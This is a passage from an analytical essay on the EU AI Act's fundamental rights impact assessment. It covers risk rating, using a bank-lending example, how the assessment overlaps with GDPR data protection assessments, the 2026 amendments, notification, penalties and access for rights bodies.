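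| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination, before review | Very high | Medium | High | High | **High** |
| Non-discrimination, after review | Low | Low | High | High | **Medium** |
| Data protection, before review | Low | Low | Low | Low | **Low** |
| Data protection, after review | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |

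The separate ratings show a large improvement for one right and a new problem for the other. If the bank averaged them, it would get "medium" both before and after the review, and might conclude that the review had achieved nothing. The separate ratings also show that the review makes wrongful refusals rarer, but no less serious for the 180 migrants who still receive one. To reduce the severity, the bank would have to make its refusals easier to understand and challenge.

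The bank might prefer to review everyone's refusals, which seems fairer and avoids singling out migrants. If officers again reversed half of the wrongful refusals, the rates would fall to 4.5% for migrants and 2% for others, so migrants would still be wrongly refused more than twice as often. It may be better to review every refusal that results from a short credit history, whoever the applicant is. This would address the cause of the disparity, though the bank would still need some data on migrants to check whether it had worked.

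### Whether rights can be rated like risks

Many lawyers will object to calling a risk of discrimination "medium". Under Article 52 of the Charter, any limitation of a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. A violation does not become lawful because it is improbable or affects few people. In an abstract included in Chair AI Regulation's *The FRIA in EU AI Act*, Theodoros Karathanasis calls the FRIA "critical yet problematic" and emphasises its focus on "interferences" with rights. This focus matters because someone can interfere with a person's rights without causing damage that would register on a scale of severity.

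Mantelero's method answers part of this objection. It rules out offsetting one right against another, the crudest kind of trade-off, and it helps a deployer decide which problem to deal with first. But it still allows trade-offs within a single right, because lower exposure brings the rating down. Suppose the bank's software automatically refused everyone of a particular nationality, and only three such people applied each year. The exposure would be low if the bank measured it against all migrants and very high if it measured it against people of that nationality, although the choice of group has no bearing on whether the rule is lawful.

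A deployer should ask whether the use is lawful before it rates anything, and should not treat a low rating as permission. Parliament's version of the duty required such a check, but the adopted Article does not. The bank's "medium" rating for non-discrimination therefore does not show whether the bank may lawfully treat migrants as it does. Rating still seems better than having no structured way of considering rights, which was the case at the organisations FRA interviewed.

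### Assessing people without asking them

Article 27 does not oblige deployers to consult the people whom a system affects, and Mantelero considers the suggestion in Recital 96 a weak substitute. The omission most weakens elements (c) and (d), where the deployer has to foresee harm to people whose lives may be very unlike those of its staff. The bank's officers know that migrants have short credit histories, but they may not know that the website rejects payslips in a foreign format. A few conversations with refused applicants could reveal this.

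A heavy consultation procedure could cost small deployers too much, but FRA managed with a small number of focus groups and interviews, and a school or town could hold one or two. Without consultation, deployers would still learn of some problems through complaints, but only from people who realise that something went wrong, and most of the applicants the bank wrongly refused would not realise it.

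A duty to consult might just add another formality, since a deployer can consult people and then ignore them. But anyone who told the deployer about a problem could at least object later that it knew.

Deployers that process personal data may encounter the question of consultation in their data protection assessment. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines the two assessments, has a heading for the opinion of data subjects in its data protection part. Article 27 does not require consultation, so the AI Office cannot make it compulsory through a template. But the Office could include a question about whom the deployer consulted and, if nobody, how the deployer knows that its lists of affected groups and risks are complete.

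## Reusing the data protection assessment and reporting the result

Most deployers that must carry out a FRIA will also need a DPIA under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires a DPIA, for example, when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that seriously affect them. A bank that scores loan applicants does this, as does a municipality that checks benefit claims with AI. Opponents therefore objected that the FRIA would make organisations do the same work twice.

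| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Any controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data | Public bodies, private entities providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers |
| Trigger | Processing likely to put people's rights at high risk | First use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| What it covers | The processing, its necessity and proportionality, risks to people's rights and freedoms, safeguards | The six elements of Article 27(1) |
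| Consulting affected people | Controller seeks their views "where appropriate" | No duty |
| Consulting an authority beforehand | Required if a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards | No duty; the deployer reports the result |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; member states decide whether public bodies pay | For most deployers, whatever national law provides |

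The DPIA is stricter in some respects. The controller must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. If the controller has to consult the data protection authority, the authority can prohibit the processing. Police forces follow a separate directive, under which they must carry out a similar assessment but need not seek the views of the people concerned.

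### From "complement" to cross-reference

Under the 2024 text, if a DPIA already met one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" it. This could mean that the deployer only had to add what the DPIA lacked, or that it also had to write a full FRIA. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act shows that the 2026 text instead lets the deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include the relevant parts in the FRIA. A new sentence in Article 27(5) requires the AI Office's template to offer both options where relevant.

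The amendment kept the condition that the DPIA must already meet the obligation in question. The deployer may rely on the DPIA only "when conducting" a FRIA, so a DPIA cannot replace one. A deployer that answers all six elements with "see DPIA" complies only if the DPIA covers all six. If the 2024 text already allowed deployers to add only what the DPIA lacked, the amendment changed little.

Including the DPIA's text in the template is safer than cross-referring to it. Article 27(3) requires the deployer to submit the completed template but does not mention the DPIA, so the authority may receive a form that refers to a document it does not have. Deployers must cooperate with the authority, so it can request the DPIA, but someone there first has to notice that the answer is missing. The AI Office could avoid this by asking deployers to attach whatever they cite.

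It is hard to establish who wanted the change. The Commission proposed the amending regulation on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains the new Article 27(4), and the adopted text does not show which of the three institutions proposed it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, welcomes the survival of FRIAs "despite industry pressure to remove or replace them", but names no company or trade association. It names the German government, but in connection with the rules for machinery. The paper urged Parliament to reject the whole regulation, so its signatories had a reason to emphasise industry pressure.

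On 20 January 2026, before the negotiators settled the wording, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. According to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026), they supported making the Act easier to apply, provided that simplification did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they stressed privacy and data protection in particular. By that standard, a cross-reference is harmless if it saves copying without hiding a missing analysis.

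### What a DPIA can supply

How much a deployer can reuse depends on its DPIA, but the usual division looks roughly like this:

| Element of the FRIA | What a DPIA can usually supply | What the deployer usually has to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | The data, their sources and the purpose of processing them | What staff do with the output and what then happens to the person |
| (b) Period and frequency | The start date and how long the deployer keeps the data | How many decisions it makes and how often it assesses the same person |
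| (c) People affected | The people whose data it processes | People affected through them, such as claimants' children, and groups the software may serve badly |
| (d) Specific risks | Harm from inaccurate, excessive or leaked data; in a good DPIA, discrimination too | Harm from automation, the system's design or non-personal data |
| (e) Human oversight | Any arrangement for a person to review automated decisions | How staff apply the provider's instructions, and whether they have the time and authority to intervene |
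| (f) If risks materialise | The response to a data breach, and procedures for access and correction | Who suspends the system, how the deployer reopens decisions and how people complain about them |

Some harm has little to do with personal data. For example, Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law. If such a tool regularly missed recent judgments in favour of tenants, it would put a tenant's right to a fair trial at risk, even if it processed no data about that tenant. A DPIA would cover little of this risk, and the court might not need to carry one out.

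Deployers can still combine the two documents. The model template from DPD en xarxa opens with a description of the project, including the AI system, followed by separate questions to determine whether the project needs a DPIA or a FRIA. About 14 of the template's 64 pages, all in the data protection part, cover necessity and proportionality. A deployer that refers to those pages in its FRIA would partly make up for the lack of a legality check in Article 27.

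### How far the objection holds

EDRi answers the duplication objection by saying the two assessments differ in scope. A DPIA deals with the effects of processing personal data, while a FRIA should cover all fundamental rights and the conditions of use, including access to services, imbalances of power and people's ability to challenge the outcome.

That answer works for the court's research tool, but less well for the bank in the earlier example. The bank processes applicants' data to score them, so wrongful refusals of migrants are a risk of that processing. The GDPR requires the bank to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, and EDRi itself accepts that a good DPIA should look at all fundamental rights. Most uses in Annex III involve evaluating or identifying individuals, so the bank is the more typical case. A DPIA should therefore already include much of what a FRIA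 must contain.

The stronger answer is EDRi's claim that the vast majority of controllers concentrate on data security in their DPIAs. Mantelero also finds that DPIAs in practice give other rights little attention. EDRi gives no figures, but FRA's interviews with providers and deployers suggest the same. If that is typical, a deployer that cross-refers to its DPIA for element (d) will often be citing a document that lacks the required analysis.

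The argument that the EU should enforce the GDPR properly instead of adding a second form justifies letting deployers reuse text, but not abolishing the FRIA. Proper enforcement would not help the tenant, and the GDPR duty has apparently not produced the broader analysis, even though it has applied since 2018 and is backed by fines. However, the same staff who wrote the narrow DPIA will often write the FRIA, and they will do better only if the new questions make them look at something else. Article 27 does have more pointed questions about groups, specific harm and oversight.

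### Notifying the authority

When the FRIA is complete, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises compliance with the Act. For a bank, this is normally the national financial supervisor.

The Act does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply to it, and the deployer need not wait before using the system. The authority can investigate later, but Article 27 allows a deployer to report a high remaining risk and go ahead. If that risk comes from processing personal data, the GDPR may still require the deployer to consult the data protection authority first. The court's research tool might not be subject to such a check.

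Article 27(3) also sets no deadline in days and does not clearly require a deployer to report later changes. A bank that starts scoring a new group of borrowers must update its FRIA, but the duty to notify the authority arises once the bank has "performed" the assessment, and the Act does not mention submitting revisions. The authority could therefore be supervising a use that differs considerably from the one it has on file.

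Under Article 46(1), an authority may allow a high-risk system into use before the provider has finished the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Only in that case, the deployer "may be exempt" from notification, though it must still carry out the FRIA. The text does not specify who grants the exemption. The authority that authorised the system will know it exists, but may not know how the deployer uses it or on whom.

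### Who can read the result

The Act does not require anyone to publish a full FRIA. Deployers that are public authorities or EU institutions, or that act on their behalf, must register their use of the system in an EU database. Under Section C of Annex VIII, they enter their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, "a summary of the findings" of the FRIA and, where applicable, a summary of the DPIA. The Act does not specify how long or detailed the FRIA summary must be.

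Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a secure section that the public cannot see. Under Article 49(4) they enter only the first three items, so even that section contains no summary of the FRIA, although these authorities can detain or deport people. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing how police software works could help people evade it. But the Act could have required a redacted summary, or at least a full one in the secure section for the supervisors who have access to it.

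Banks, insurers and private hospitals do not register their use unless they act for a public authority. A rejected loan applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority but has no right under Article 27 to see the bank's assessment. A journalist could try to obtain a public body's assessment under national freedom of information law, subject to its exceptions.

### Penalties

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists. The list includes the general duties of deployers in Article 26, but not Article 27. The legislators added an entry to the list in 2026 but did not add Article 27.

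Skipping a FRIA can still lead to a penalty. Article 99(1) requires member states to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. The amount will depend on national law, and each state also decides how far it fines its own public authorities. Many of the deployers that must carry out a FRIA are public bodies, which may face no fine in some countries.

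The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €750,000. The 2026 regulation created another exception for systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose AI model. For these systems, the AI Office can impose the fines in Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed" in that paragraph. The exception covers deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider, so a private hospital that buys its software from an outside company remains under national law.

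The penalties are uneven. A public authority that fails to register its use breaches Article 26 and can be fined up to €15 million, if its member state fines public authorities. If it registers but never carries out the FRIA, the Act sets no amount for that failure. A deployer that misleads an authority in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, but a FRIA notification is not a reply to a request. A deployer that submits a misleading notification therefore seems to risk that fine only if the authority asks follow-up questions and the deployer misleads it again.

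### Access for equality and rights bodies

Article 77 lets national authorities that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, see documents that the public cannot, if they need those documents to fulfil their mandates. It does not cover campaign groups or journalists. The 2024 text let these authorities request and access documents under the Act without specifying that they had to go through another authority. Since 2026 they have had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents "without undue delay" and, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer.

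EDRi objects that this indirect route adds friction and weakens independent oversight, especially of police and migration authorities. A recital partly addresses this by stating that rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. For FRIAs, the new route may even be convenient, because an equality body that suspects discrimination in lending has no public register of the banks that use AI, while the market surveillance authority should already have their notifications. The risk of friction and weaker oversight is greater when the authority is slow or reads "necessary" narrowly, because Article 77 sets no fixed deadline and a body without direct powers depends on the authority's cooperation.

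### A paper exercise?

Critics fear that deployers will complete the form and change nothing. EDRi warns that deployers could treat the FRIA as a box to tick using existing DPIA paperwork, and the thin procedural rules that CECU criticised give this fear some support. A private lender assesses itself, needs no approval, publishes nothing and may face only a small national penalty. If it finds a serious problem, describing it vaguely is much cheaper than fixing it.

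In a statement from FRA, its director, Sirpa Rautio, defends assessing rights risks as "good practice and good for business". Rautio argues that it helps build trustworthy AI and gives companies legal certainty, and accepts simplification only if it does not come at the expense of rights. But if assessing rights so clearly benefited companies, some of the organisations in FRA's own study should have been doing it in a structured way, and none was. They may not have known how, in which case the template will help. But the benefit may also go mainly to the people whom the software would otherwise have harmed, which would leave companies little commercial reason to assess the risks thoroughly.

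A better defence is that a specific written answer gives others something to hold the deployer to. If the gap between migrants and other applicants reached four percentage points and the bank in the example carried on, a supervisor or an equality body could point to the bank's own two-point limit. They couldn't do this if the bank had written only "we monitor for bias". Stricter sanctions would not be enough to prevent such vague answers, since the DPIA is backed by fines and still tends to be narrow. The authority also has to read the forms and send back the vague ones.

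It is uncertain whether authorities will have the staff for this. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on their resources and on the penalties member states have imposed. The duty will have applied for only eight months by then, so a further report on how enforcement is organised, due a year later, may offer better evidence.
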